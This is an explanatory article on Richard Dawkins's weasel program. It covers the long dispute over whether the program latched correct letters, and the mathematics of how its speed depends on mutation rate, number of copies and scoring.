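# Dawkins's weasel program: the disputes over latching and over its fixed target

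## What did Dawkins's weasel program do, and what was it for?

The weasel program is a short computer program that Richard Dawkins, a zoologist at Oxford, described in *The Blind Watchmaker*, his 1986 book on evolution by natural selection. It starts with 28 random characters, copies them many times with occasional errors, keeps the copy most like the *Hamlet* line "Methinks it is like a weasel", and repeats the process with that copy. It produces the line in a few dozen rounds. Dawkins wrote the program to illustrate one point about probability, and his discussion of it takes up about four pages. People have argued ever since about whether the program froze each letter once it was right, and whether a program that already contains the finished sentence can show anything about evolution, which has no target.

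The point about probability answers an old argument against Darwin, that living things have parts that fit together in ways chance alone would almost never produce. Critics of evolution like to calculate how improbable this is, and Dawkins does one such calculation himself. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, consists of four chains of amino acids. One of these chains is 146 units long, and each unit can be any of 20 kinds, so there are 20^146 possible chains, roughly a 1 followed by 190 zeros. A single random shuffle would almost certainly not produce the right one. Dawkins accepts the arithmetic but objects that no Darwinian believes haemoglobin arose that way.

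He calls that process single-step selection. Things are sorted once, and each new try starts from nothing. Waves sort pebbles into bands by size this way, and clouds come to look like animals in the same way (the subject of the conversation in *Hamlet* that the line comes from). In cumulative selection, the results of one round of sorting go into the next. This requires the things being selected to reproduce, or do something like it, because otherwise improvements are lost.

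To quantify the difference, Dawkins borrows the monkey who types out Shakespeare if given long enough. He simplifies the task by giving the monkey a keyboard with only 26 capital letters and a space bar, and having it type just the one line, which is 28 characters long including spaces. Each try is 28 keystrokes. The monkey has a 1 in 27 chance of getting the first letter right, 1 in 729 of getting the first two, and about 1 in 282 billion of getting the first word. Its chance of getting the whole line right is 1 in 27^28, or about 1 in 1.2 × 10^40. Dawkins had his eleven-month-old daughter do the random typing before he wrote a program to do it.

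### The algorithm

The version with cumulative selection changes the procedure but not the keyboard or the line. As Dawkins describes it, the computer does the following:

1. It makes a random string of 28 characters.
2. It copies that string repeatedly, with some chance of random error in the copying.
3. It compares the copies with the target phrase, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and picks the one that resembles it most, "however slightly".
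4. It copies the winner in the same way, and carries on until a copy matches the target.

Step 3 needs a rule for scoring each copy, which computer scientists call a fitness function. Dawkins speaks only of resemblance, but the natural way to measure it is to count the positions where the copy and the target match, as Wesley Elsberry does in *The “Weasel” Saga*, a series of blog posts with a working version of the program. The chance of error in step 2 is the mutation rate. In Elsberry's version, it is the chance that the computer redraws a given letter at random from all 27 symbols, so occasionally a redrawn letter comes out the same as before.

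Dawkins does not say what mutation rate he used, how many copies he made in each generation, or what the program did when two copies tied. These details mattered little for his purpose, but leaving them out makes his description of the program incomplete. Elsberry points out that nothing in the description guarantees that the program will ever stop, and with badly chosen settings it may run indefinitely. Since Dawkins's runs did finish, Elsberry infers that he had picked settings that work.

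At a mutation rate of zero, every copy is identical to its parent and the string never changes. At a mutation rate of 1, the computer redraws every letter of every copy, so a copy inherits nothing and the program is back to typing at random. The hopeless search and the quick one therefore differ in how much of the parent each copy keeps. Elsberry notes that you don't need a separate program for single-step selection, because you can run the weasel program with the mutation rate set to 1.

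Copying with errors doesn't improve the phrase on its own. With Elsberry's settings of 250 copies per generation and a mutation rate of 1 in 27, the average copy of a parent with 20 of its 28 letters right loses about 0.7 of a correct letter and gains about 0.01. The loss is larger because the parent has more right letters to spoil than wrong ones to fix, and a redrawn wrong letter has only a 1 in 27 chance of coming out right. The typical copy is therefore worse than its parent, or at best no better. But roughly one copy in 190 is an improvement, and the chance of finding at least one among 250 copies is a little under three in four. All the progress comes from the next step, in which the computer keeps the best of the varied copies that the errors produced and discards the other 249.

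*Skeptic* magazine credits Richard Hardison with independently devising much the same demonstration, using the phrase "To be or not to be", but the procedure it describes differs from Dawkins's. The computer draws letters until it gets a T, then until it gets an O, and so on through all 13 letters, which should take about 340 draws on average. It doesn't copy strings or select between them, and it can't lose a correct letter. Dawkins describes no such letter-by-letter routine, although it was later disputed whether his program protected correct letters.

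### The printed runs

Dawkins reports three runs, which reached the target in 43, 64 and 41 generations. Each starts from a string that, apart from a letter or two, he had already printed as a sample of random typing. For the first run he prints the first winner and then every tenth one. The right-hand column below shows how many letters match the target.

| Generation | Winning string | Letters right (of 28) |
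|---|---|---|
| First winner | `WDLTMNLT DTJBSWIRZREZLMQCO P` | 4 |
| 10 | `MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P` | 11 |
| 20 | `MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL` | 20 |
| 30 | `METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL` | 24 |
| 40 | `METHINKS IT IS LIKE I WEASEL` | 27 |
| 43 | `METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL` | 28 |

Dawkins jokes that the first winner is not an obvious improvement on the random string it came from, but it does have four letters right instead of three, because a K in the fourteenth place has become an S. The whole procedure depends on steps of about this size. Progress can be slow near the end. The second run had 25 letters right by generation 30 but needed another 34 generations for the last three. It made no net progress between generations 40 and 50, when the same two positions were wrong at both points, though with different wrong letters in them.

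Dawkins first wrote the program in BASIC, a slow language for beginners, and its first run took about half an hour. When he rewrote it in Pascal, it took 11 seconds. He estimates that the same computer, working at the same rate by single-step selection, would take about 10^30 years, which is more than 10^18 times the age of the universe.

These figures allow a crude guess at one of the missing settings, the number of copies per generation. Random typing needs about 1.2 × 10^40 tries on average, so a computer would have to test roughly 400 strings a second to finish in 10^30 years. If the Pascal version ran at that speed, a run of 43 generations in 11 seconds would allow about 100 copies per generation. But Dawkins gave the years only as a round power of ten and doesn't say which run took 11 seconds, so the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller. Elsberry printed a sample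 run with 250 copies per generation that took 41 generations and tested 10,250 strings, fewer than random typing needs by a factor of about 10^36.

That gap is all the program demonstrates, and it supports a fairly narrow claim. The odds of getting something complex in one step are a poor guide to the odds of getting it in stages, provided that a partial success counts for something and that copies inherit it. People who use the haemoglobin calculation against Darwin have worked out the one-step odds and mistaken them for the odds of getting there in stages. Dawkins finds it amazing that anyone still does this. He says that chance is a minor ingredient in Darwinism and that the main ingredient, cumulative selection, is the opposite of random.

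Both provisos hold in the weasel program because Dawkins wrote it that way. Every correct letter adds one to the score regardless of the other 27, so METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL gets 24 points out of 28 even though it is useless as a sentence. Running the program can't show whether half-finished organs earn this kind of partial credit in biology. Dawkins knew he had to make that case separately, and his arguments for it don't depend on the program. In the chapter before, he disputes a writer's claim that each of the cuckoo's adaptations for laying in other birds' nests is useless without the rest. In the chapter after, he argues that 5 per cent of normal vision is much better than none, and 6 per cent better than 5.

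The other proviso is inheritance, which Dawkins illustrates with clouds. Clouds break up into smaller clouds, but a weasel-shaped cloud does not produce weasel-shaped offspring, and its shape doesn't affect how many offspring it has. So clouds can't undergo cumulative selection. The program has copying from the start. Dawkins says that the blind forces of nature did at some point set up the necessary conditions on Earth, but the program doesn't help explain how.

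### "Misleading in important ways"

About a page after the printed runs, Dawkins warns that the model, though useful for explaining the two kinds of selection, is "misleading in important ways". He spells out one problem, which critics would later press hardest. In every generation the computer judges the copies by their likeness to a distant target, and nothing in nature does that. Evolution has no long-term goal. The criterion is always short-term, either survival or, more generally, success in reproducing. If a lineage seems in hindsight to have been heading for some destination, that is a by-product of many generations of short-term selection.

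He did not think that it defeated the argument. Later in the chapter he compares jumping to a distant point in a single random leap with walking there, with a small coin as a reward for each step in the right direction. He then cautions that evolution never homes in on distant targets, but says the argument still works if the "target" is anything that would improve an animal's chances of survival. The argument depends heavily on this substitution, which replaces a fixed sentence with a standard that applies afresh in each generation. It also requires that small steps can keep meeting that standard.

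His remedy at the time was a second program, which takes up most of the rest of the chapter. It breeds drawings that he calls biomorphs. Nine numbers, the "genes", control how a simple branching figure grows on the screen. Each offspring differs from its parent by 1 in one of the nine, so a parent can have 18 kinds of offspring. A person picks one from each litter to breed from, and there is no stored picture to match. Dawkins expected trees, but starting from a single dot, he got something like an insect within 29 generations. He had not saved its genes and had great trouble finding it again. He considered the program an improvement on the monkeys but still deficient, because a person did the choosing, which makes it a model of artificial selection. He thought a proper simulation would have the figures live or die in a hostile environment, preferably one with predators and prey that were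 also evolving, and that writing it might be beyond him.

The weasel program takes up pages 46 to 50 of the printed book, in a chapter of about thirty pages, and most of the rest of the chapter is about the biomorphs. Early readers could miss the weasel. The reviewer for the London Review of Books called cumulative selection the key to the problem of good design and spent several paragraphs on the biomorphs, which he had tried out. He referred to the weasel only as part of "a series of computer programs", without naming it.

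The program has lasted as a teaching device, though. Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, attributes its appeal to its being an algorithm, a list of instructions that any suitable machine can carry out. This turns natural selection into a mechanical procedure and makes it less mysterious. Bullock adds that the same simplicity may confuse people about selection in nature, which has no prearranged target. Teachers still use versions of the program. The Computational Model Library's *Dawkins Weasel*, written for biology classes, lets students enter their own target phrase, set the mutation rate and number of offspring, and switch selection off to see what happens without it.

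## Did the program latch correct letters?

A program latches if it has a rule that stops a letter from changing once it matches the target. If the M of METHINKS appeared, it would stay for the rest of the run, and the program would change only the letters that were still wrong. A program without this rule can still show apparent latching, meaning that its output looks the same. Every letter in every copy can change, but copies that lose a correct letter are seldom selected, so correct letters seem fixed in the strings that are.

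Latching would change what the program illustrates. To latch, a program has to check each letter against the target and exempt the correct ones from copying errors, whereas Dawkins's procedure needs only a total score for each copy. Nothing in biology corresponds to that exemption, since a gene that works well can still mutate. If Dawkins had built it in, critics could fairly say that the results he credited to selection came from protecting correct letters.

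The latching account comes mainly from William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who argues for intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by a designing mind. Glenn Branch traces its history in *Weaseling It Right At Last*, from the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution. In a 1999 essay, Dembski wrote that the computer starts with a random string, alters all of it at random, then leaves alone any letter that matches the target and alters only the rest. He repeated this account in a 2000 conference paper and in his book *No Free Lunch*. Elsberry, then a graduate student, wrote to him in October 2000 to ask where the second and third steps came from, but got no reply. Branch notes that Dembski was busy at the time with a dispute at Baylor University, in which he lost the directorship of a research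 centre.

### The book's wording

Dawkins's description doesn't contain those steps. His computer picks the best of many copies, whereas Dembski's version has only a single string, so the procedures differ in more than whether correct letters can change back.

Dawkins also never mentions protecting correct letters. This is an argument from silence, and he omits the mutation rate and the number of copies too. But those are settings that a reader can vary, while a rule protecting correct letters would be an extra step in the procedure. It would be a strange step to leave out of a passage about selection, because it would let a string reach the target without being selected over other copies.

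According to Elsberry, when he asked Dawkins in 2000, Dawkins also denied that the program latched letters. The denial is second-hand and came 14 years after the book, but it is the closest thing to testimony from Dawkins, who wrote the program.

Ian Musgrave, another critic of intelligent design, makes a weaker argument in *Weasles on Parade* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009). He wrote a latching version for comparison, and says that keeping track of the matched positions was so tedious that he can't imagine Dawkins bothering with it in a quick BASIC program. But it needn't be tedious, because the program already compares every letter with the target to score each copy, and latching would need only one more comparison before each mutation.

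### "Partitioned search"

Dembski and Marks (2009) described the latching version in an engineering journal. Their paper, *Conservation of Information in Search*, calls it partitioned search and cites *The Blind Watchmaker* for it. Their example uses the weasel line, with asterisks for spaces. The first string, `SCITAMROFN*IYRANOITULOVE*SAM`, has two letters right. The computer keeps those and redraws the other 26, which gives `OOT*DENGISEDESEHT*ERA*NETSIL`. The newly correct letters are then "ratcheted into place" too.

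Neither string is Dawkins's output. Read backwards, the first contains "evolutionary informatics", with the space one letter late, and the second reads "Listen are these designed too". Dembski and Marks gave their field the name evolutionary informatics, so they presumably made up both strings as a joke. They also missed the A when scoring the second string, so they count seven correct letters instead of eight.

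On the next page, the same paper analyses a search much closer to the one in the book. One parent has two mutated children, the fitter child becomes the next parent, and no letter is protected. But the example is a string of binary digits, and Dembski and Marks don't connect it with Dawkins.

Dembski presented the partitioned search as a criticism of Dawkins. When he announced the paper on his blog, Uncommon Descent, in Dembski (2009), *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, he told readers which page critiqued the weasel example. Within minutes a commenter asked whether Dawkins had really used a partitioned search, and another pointed out that the book doesn't mention freezing letters. Dembski replied that freezing made no difference, because either way the program contains the target, measures how close each string is to it, and reaches it quickly. He closed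 the comments soon afterwards.

He was right that an objection to the built-in target doesn't depend on latching, but the paper's calculation does. Its formula for the chance of success gives the probability that every letter has come up right at least once, which is enough only if a letter stays right from then on. The formula therefore describes a different program from the one in the book.

### What the printed strings can tell

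The main evidence for latching is the printed output. *Dembski Weasels Out* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009), also by Musgrave, quotes a March 2009 post in which Dembski lines up the winners in a fixed-width font and reads up the columns from the target. Once the right letter appears in a column, it never changes. In the first run, which has six printed winners, a correct letter could have changed by the next printed string in 86 cases, but none did.

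Musgrave answers that Dawkins printed only the winning string from every tenth generation. A run of 64 generations with 100 copies each would produce 6,400 strings, enough to fill about 160 pages. A letter could disappear and come back between two printed lines. More importantly, copies that lose a correct letter are less likely to win and be printed.

A short calculation shows how strong this second effect is. Suppose the current string has 27 letters right, the mutation rate is 5%, and the computer makes 100 copies. A redrawn letter comes out the same 1 time in 27, so each correct letter has a 0.05 × 26/27, or about 0.048, chance of going wrong. The probability that a copy keeps all 27 is about (1 − 0.048)^27, or 0.264, so around 26 of the 100 copies should be at least as good as their parent. The winning score can fall only if no copy keeps all 27, which has a probability of (1 − 0.264)^100,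 or about 5 × 10^-14. With 10 copies instead of 100, the probability is about 5%.

The number of copies therefore matters a great deal. In *The Original Weasels?* (2009), the blogger DiEb calculated exact odds for a whole run of a variant in which the computer redraws exactly one letter in each copy. This variant has no latching rule either.

| Copies per generation | Runs in which the winning score falls at least once |
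|---|---|
| 10 | 99.999% |
| 30 | 83.9% |
| 50 | 30.0% |
| 70 | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

In this variant, a winner can't lose a correct letter unless its score falls, because only one letter changes at a time. When several letters can change at once, a copy can also lose one correct letter and gain another, which leaves its score level with that of an unchanged copy. With 27 letters right, a 5% mutation rate and 100 copies, about one winner in 400 is a swap like this, assuming that the program doesn't favour any copy in a tie. Around the middle of a run, it is closer to one in 100. That averages roughly half a swap per run, so even if Dawkins had printed every winner, about three runs in five would show no loss of a correct letter.

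The unbroken columns are therefore weak evidence of latching. A latching program would always produce them, but at plausible settings a program without latching would also produce them more often than not, and printing only every tenth winner makes them even more likely. Elsberry reached much the same conclusion from test runs.

His sample run in *The “Weasel” Saga* lists all 41 winners, and none of them loses a correct letter, although the code, which anyone can read, has no rule against losing one. The letters that are still wrong do change. The first letter goes from W to D to G, back to W, and later to J before settling on M.

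Musgrave got similar results by changing only the number of copies. An extract from his run with 100 copies looks completely latched, but with 50 the same program loses a correct S in "weasel" and, a few generations later, a correct T in "it". He says that someone who saw only the winners of generations 130 and 140 in the 50-copy run would take it for latching, but the S is correct in generation 130 and wrong in generation 140. His general point still holds for larger numbers of copies, which Dawkins's results suggest Dawkins used.

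### A defence, and a test that the printed run fails

Henry Norman, who says he is not an advocate of intelligent design, defends the latching reading in *Analyzing Dawkins' Weasels* (2010). He thinks Dawkins's program made perhaps 100 offspring per generation and protected correct letters. He finds the speed incredible. The first run gains nine correct letters between generations 10 and 20, and he puts the odds of that at (1/27)^9, or about one in 7.6 trillion. He takes this as a sign of cheating, with many mutations in each offspring, all favourable.

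But (1/27)^9 is the probability that nine particular letters all come out correct in a single try. Ten generations of 100 copies give 1,000 tries, each gain needs only one wrong letter to become correct, and the program keeps the gains. DiEb's one-letter variant, with 100 copies and no protection for correct letters, takes about 11 generations on average to get from 11 correct letters to 20. Dawkins's run took ten generations, and Elsberry's, with 250 copies, gained ten letters over the same span.

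The letters that are still wrong in the printed run are also evidence against partitioned search, which redraws every wrong letter in every round. At generation 10, 17 of Dawkins's letters are wrong, and 15 of those are the same as in the first winner. For example, `WDLTMNLT` has become `MDLDMNLS`, where the first D, the second M and both Ls are wrong letters that have not changed. If the computer had redrawn the wrong letters each time, each would have had a 1 in 26 chance of matching the old one, and the chance of 15 or more matches out of 17 would be about 1 in 10^19. Dembski's three steps therefore could not realistically have produced the string that Dawkins printed.

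This doesn't rule out every kind of latching. A program could make many copies with few errors in each and still protect the correct letters. The printed strings can't show whether Dawkins's program protected them, so any evidence against this kind of latching has to come from another source.

### The BBC film

In 1987 the BBC series *Horizon* broadcast a film based on the book, in which Dawkins runs a weasel program and the letters on the screen are legible. Elsberry wrote to Dembski and Marks in March 2009 that the film plainly showed no latching, and he published the letter in *Dembski, “Weasel”, and Video-Level Evidence*.

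Dembski, the main proponent of the view that the program latched correct letters, conceded that the program in the film did not. In the post that Musgrave quotes, he described it as a program without locking, in which letters "appear, disappear, and then reappear". But he then wondered whether it was the same program as the one in the book.

Musgrave thinks it was, and that the film looks different because the screen shows all the copies, not just the winners. If so, the letters that vanish may belong to copies that lost, and the film can't show that a winner lost a correct letter. The film would still count against latching, because a program that protects correct letters never makes a copy without them.

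Norman objects that nobody knows what produced the display. That is true, and a television crew could in principle have filmed something made up for effect. But Dawkins was demonstrating the program from a book he had published the year before. If the book's program latched, he must have written a version that protected correct letters, never mentioned the protection, and removed it for television. Elsberry finds this absurd, and it is at least much more complicated than supposing that Dawkins used the same kind of program throughout.

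### The contest for the code

The original code would settle the matter, but Dawkins no longer has it. On 26 August 2009, shortly after the paper came out, Denyse O'Leary offered a prize on Uncommon Descent for a copy. Musgrave was puzzled that she didn't ask Dawkins how he had done it. In *Of Weasels and weasling* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009), he adds that programs he wrote for his own laboratory in the same period have also disappeared, and that even if an old disk turned up, a machine to read it would be hard to find. According to *Weasel Ware*, a web page of Dembski and Marks's Evolutionary Informatics Lab, the contest drew more than 375 responses but no definitive code.

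It did bring in two Pascal programs from someone using the name Oxfordensis, who said that Dawkins had used the first for the book and the second for the film. Dembski called them the best candidates so far. The first is the one-letter variant described above, with 100 copies per generation and no latching rule. DiEb calculates that it needs 47.6 generations on average, with a standard deviation of 11.7, so Dawkins's 43, 64 and 41 would be ordinary results.

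The second program makes one copy at a time, changes one letter in it, and keeps whichever of parent and copy has the higher score. DiEb calls this implicit latching. The change can spoil a correct letter, but that copy always scores lower than its parent and is discarded, so the surviving string never loses a correct letter. The program takes 2,969 steps on average, too many to have produced the runs of 41 to 64 generations.

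Tom English, a computer scientist, also rejected the first program. In English (2009), *Never look a gift weasel in the mouth*, he gives it only a 0.037 probability of improving as fast as Dawkins's example, which by his count goes from 3 correct letters to 22 in 19 generations. But he miscounted. The printed winners go from 4 to 20, which takes the program between 18 and 19 generations on average, so Dawkins's run is close to the program's average.

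His other objection is harder to answer. Nobody knows who Oxfordensis was, and anyone with a copy of the book could have written a program to fit the three published run lengths. A good fit shows only that Dawkins could have used this program or one like it.

Dembski was less cautious. *Dembski haplessly admits to plagiarism?* (2010) quotes him as saying that his group would treat the two programs as the originals from then on. It also reports that a 2010 paper he wrote with Marks and two others analyses both. If the first program is the original, the 2009 paper was wrong about the weasel, because that program does not use partitioned search.

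The *Weasel Ware* page from Dembski's own lab later explained that he and Marks had inferred a partitioned search from the way correct letters stay in place, and called that interpretation "wrong". It reasons that Dawkins must have used more than one child per generation because he writes of "phrases" in the plural. He did use more than one, but a program could make many copies per generation and still protect their correct letters.

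In *Being as Communion* (2014), Dembski describes the program correctly, using his own illustrative settings of 100 copies and a 5% mutation rate. Branch notes that Dembski doesn't acknowledge the earlier mistake or mention Elsberry. In the book's sample run, a correct A changes to an I between the seventh and eighth generations. If that run used the same settings, the winning copy must have gained a correct letter elsewhere, because the chance of the winning score falling so early in a run is practically zero.

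There is little reason to believe that Dawkins used a program that made many copies and protected their correct letters. He didn't describe such protection and reportedly denied it, the film shows a program without it, and his results don't require it. Norman has insisted on seeing the source code, though, and without it nobody can completely rule out such a program.

### Where the latching version may have come from

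Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology who rejects creationism, also describes a latching version, so the idea isn't confined to Dawkins's opponents. In his textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (2000) imagines a device like a combination lock, with 19 disks that each carry the 26 letters of the alphabet. If you spin all the disks together, you will practically never see METHINKSITISAWEASEL. But if each disk freezes once it shows the right letter while you keep spinning the others, the message soon appears. Sober uses this to explain the difference between random variation and selective retention, and credits Dawkins with the example.

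He also says that Dawkins took it from Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist. Simon's example was a safe whose dials click when they reach the right setting, so a thief can set each dial by ear and not touch it again. This is latching, and it makes sense for a safe because dials stay where you leave them. Sober's disks, which omit the word LIKE, seem to combine Simon's safe with Dawkins's sentence.

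Dawkins used a safe to explain cumulative selection in the *Horizon* film. As Steve Matheson recounts in *weasels clouds and biomorphs part i* (2009), the safe opens slightly and lets out a little money each time someone enters a correct number. Dawkins was not describing the weasel program, but a viewer could easily have assumed that the program fixed correct letters in the same way.

Another possible source of the latching idea is Richard Hardison's TOBEORNOTTOBE program, which redraws each letter until it is correct. Stansfield's *Skeptic* article *Hamlet Revisited* treats it and Dawkins's program as versions of the same metaphor, and says that Dawkins calls Hardison's procedure "ratcheted cumulative selection". Dembski and Marks also write of letters being ratcheted, but the shared word doesn't show that they got the idea from Hardison.

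This history doesn't show where Dembski got his version. This edition of Sober's book came out after Dembski's 1999 essay, so it can't have been the source, although both could have drawn on something earlier. Dembski may also have relied on the printed strings alone, which look latched if the reader forgets the copies that weren't selected.

The mistake is still easy to make. Mind Matters' *Dawkins’ Dubious Double Weasel and the Combinatorial Cataclysm* (2022) describes a program that changes one letter at a time and keeps the new string only if the score goes up. This resembles Oxfordensis's second program, and in both the surviving string can never lose a correct letter. *The Blind Watchmaker*, a course exercise in the programming language R, has students run a full partitioned search on a target sentence of their choice. The code stores the positions of the correct letters in a variable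 called `fixed` and redraws all the other letters in each generation. With selection switched off, it never fixes any letters, so students who switch "selection" on or off are actually switching the latch.

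## What does the program's speed depend on?

With suitable settings, the weasel program finishes in a few dozen generations, but with a higher mutation rate it can stall with about two thirds of the letters right. Its speed depends on the mutation rate, the number of copies, and how much information the score gives about each copy. It also depends on Dawkins's decision to give credit for each correct letter separately. Most of the argument over whether the program's speed has any bearing on biology is about this scoring rule.

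### Counting correct letters

The easiest way to calculate the program's speed is to track only how many letters are right, not which ones. If the current string has 20 letters right, the chance that the next winner has 21 doesn't depend on which 20 they are or how the string got them. The number of correct letters is therefore a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. *Efficient Per Query Information Extraction from a Hamming Oracle* (Ewert, Montañez, Dembski and Marks, 2010) treats several versions of the program this way.

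Their simplest version redraws one randomly chosen letter in each copy, like the first of the two Oxfordensis programs. Let L be the length of the phrase (28), N the number of symbols (27), c the number of letters already right, and M the number of copies. A copy improves if the computer picks one of the L − c wrong letters and draws the right symbol for it, which has a probability of (L − c)/(NL). It gets worse if the computer picks one of the c correct letters and draws any of the other 26 symbols, which has a probability of (N − 1)c/(NL). For a whole generation:

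- the winning score rises with probability 1 − [1 − (L − c)/(NL)]^M
- the winning score falls with probability [(N − 1)c/(NL)]^M

The score rises if at least one copy improves and falls only if every copy gets worse, so having more copies makes a rise more likely and a fall less likely.

The search slows down because fewer letters are left to fix, while the chance of fixing any particular one stays the same. With 100 copies and one letter right, which is about what a random string has, 97% of generations gain a letter. That falls to 85% with 14 right, 33% with 25 right, and 12% with 27 right. The last letter takes about 8 generations on average, and the last eight together take about 25, more than all the earlier ones combined.

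Ewert and colleagues also cover the version that fits Dawkins's description, in which any number of letters can change at once. If the mutation rate is μ, each wrong letter becomes correct with probability μ/N, and each correct letter becomes wrong with probability μ(N − 1)/N. A copy's score changes by the number of letters that become correct minus the number that become wrong, and the copy with the highest score is the next winner.

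With a mutation rate of 5%, 100 copies and 27 letters right, a copy completes the phrase if it keeps all 27 (probability 0.264) and fixes the last letter (probability 0.05/27, or 0.00185). Each copy therefore has about 1 chance in 2,050. The chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 4.8%, so the last letter takes about 21 generations on average. The last three take about 38. Dawkins's second run was close to that, needing 34 generations for its last three letters, but his mutation rate can't be inferred from a single run with unknown settings.

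### Too many errors, or too few copies

A higher mutation rate corrects more of the wrong letters but also spoils more of the correct ones. The table shows the net effect when one letter is still wrong and each generation has 100 copies.

| Mutation rate | Generations that find the last letter | Generations that lose ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6% | practically none |
| 3.7% (1 in 27) | 5.0% | practically none |
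| 5% | 4.8% | practically none |
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 0.8% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 72% |

The best mutation rate for this step is about 3.7%, at which copies differ from their parent by an average of one letter. Elsberry chose almost the same rate, 1 in 27. Slightly higher or lower rates work almost as well. But at 10% the program moves away from the target about once in 900 generations, and at 20% it does so in most generations.

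At a 20% mutation rate, only about 1 copy in 320 keeps all 27 correct letters, so a batch of 100 usually contains none. A run at this rate stalls well before that point. It hovers around 19 correct letters, where a gain and a loss are about equally likely, at a little over 10% each. With 20 right, a loss is about twice as likely as a gain. Ewert and colleagues found the same sudden collapse in performance. In their example, a search with one letter to go makes ten changes in each copy, so it takes very long to find the last small improvement.

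More copies per generation can make such a search succeed, but they require more computation. With 2,000 copies per generation at the 20% rate, finding the last letter again takes a little over 20 generations, but the computer has to score about 45,000 strings, compared with 2,100 at the 5% rate.

The best error rate falls as the string improves. When no letters are correct, the program can redraw all of them without losing a correct one, but later redraws put correct letters at risk. Ewert and colleagues therefore also calculate results for a version that uses the best rate at each stage. That version has to lower its error rate as it nears the target, and nothing in Dawkins's description suggests that his program did.

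Computer scientists have proved where this kind of failure begins in a simpler problem called OneMax. A string of zeros and ones is scored by its number of ones, as in a weasel program with a two-letter alphabet and a target of all ones. The program makes copies of one parent, flips each digit in them with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, and keeps the best copy. It discards the parent, which is known as comma selection. In plus selection, the parent competes with its copies and survives if they are all worse.

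*Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates* (2018) reports a 2007 proof by Jägersküpper and Storch that comma selection goes from hopeless to efficient as the number of copies grows, with the change at some multiple of the logarithm of n. They left a wide gap between the numbers of copies they could show were too few and those they could show were enough. Rowe and Sudholt later closed the gap, putting the threshold at approximately the logarithm of n to the base e/(e − 1), where e is about 2.718.

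The base of the logarithm comes from the share of copies with no errors, which is about 1/e, or 37%, at this mutation rate. The chance that every one of M copies has an error is therefore about (1 − 1/e)^M. The threshold is the M at which this chance falls to 1/n, which is about 15 copies for a string of 1,000 digits and 30 for a string of a million.

Below the threshold, the search takes a very long time on long strings. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) cites Rowe and Sudholt's proof of a lower limit on that time and adds an upper limit. With half the threshold number of copies, the two results put the running time between e^(an^(1/4)) and e^(bn^(1/2)), where a and b are constants. Both limits eventually outgrow any power of n.

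These theorems concern very long binary strings, so they don't give a number for the weasel phrase, but the same comparison can be made for it directly. At a mutation rate of 1 in 27 with one letter still wrong, a generation of 11 copies has about a 0.56% chance of completing the phrase and the same chance of ending up with fewer correct letters. With fewer copies, losing letters is more likely than completing the phrase, and with 100 copies the chance of losing letters is negligible.

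The theory also explains why keeping the parent matters so little. *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA* (2019) considers programs that keep several parents. If they make comfortably more than e copies for each parent, a discarded good string will almost certainly reappear among its own offspring. For a single parent, Jägersküpper and Storch proved a counterpart of apparent latching: with enough copies, comma and plus selection are very likely to behave identically for a long stretch of the run.

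### Generations and queries

The number of generations is a poor measure of a search's work, because a generation can contain one string or a thousand. A fairer unit is the query, one candidate string submitted for scoring. In the one-letter version, getting the last letter right takes 8 generations and about 810 queries with 100 copies per generation, but 1.4 generations and about 1,360 queries with 1,000 copies.

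The latched version is a good example of why the unit matters. Dembski and Marks's partitioned search submits one string at a time. A given letter is still wrong after Q queries with probability (1 − 1/N)^Q, so it has been found with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^Q. The L letters are drawn independently, so the chance of having the whole phrase within Q queries is

(1 − (1 − 1/N)^Q)^L

*Weasel Ware* gives a median of about 98 queries to reach the weasel phrase. The mean is about 104.

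Latching makes the program faster when both versions are measured in queries. Comparing those 98 queries with Dawkins's 41 to 64 generations makes latching look slower only because the units differ.

| Program | Generations on average | Queries on average |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioned search | 104 | 104 |
| One copy at a time, one letter changed, worse copies rejected | 2,969 | 2,969 |
| 100 copies, one letter changed in each, best copy kept | 47.6 | 4,760 |
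| Random typing | 1.2 × 10^40 | 1.2 × 10^40 |

Partitioned search needs about 46 times fewer queries than the 100-copy program, mostly because each query returns more information. The program that rejects worse copies never loses a correct letter either, but it receives only a total score, so it can test only one position at a time. Partitioned search receives a separate result for each letter, so it can test all the wrong ones at once. It therefore needs about 28 times fewer queries than the program that rejects worse copies, 28 being the number of positions. The 100-copy program needs the most queries because it often produces several improved copies in the same generation and can use only one.

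Freezing the letters therefore does affect the speed, although Dembski was right that the program is quick either way.

Whether to measure speed in queries or generations depends on the question. On a computer that scores strings one after another, the number of queries determines the running time. In a population, the offspring live and die at the same time, so a larger litter doesn't make a generation longer. Generations are therefore the more natural measure of time there.

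The mutations also affect the speed. In *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*, Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing (2016) analyse a program that works on strings of n positions, each with r possible values. It makes one copy at a time, changes each position with probability 1/n, and keeps the parent if the copy is worse. They prove that it needs about e(r − 1)n ln n queries, which is about 6,600 for the weasel's 28 positions and 27 symbols.

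Their score differs from Dawkins's because it measures how far each value is from the right one, so an L would be nearly right where an M was needed. If the program replaces values at random, this extra detail hardly helps, because each position still has to land exactly on its target. Counting mismatches, as the weasel program does, gives a similar figure of about 6,300. But if each change moves a value up or down by one, the score shows at once whether the move was in the right direction, and the time grows only as nr + n log n.

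### From letters to genes

The mathematician Wilf and the biologist Ewens used latched letters to model genomes in *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), which answers the objection that evolution would have needed more time than the Earth has had. Each letter stands for a locus, a gene's position in the genome, and a correct letter stands for an improved version of that gene. Each round consists of a guess at every locus that still needs improving, and correct guesses are kept.

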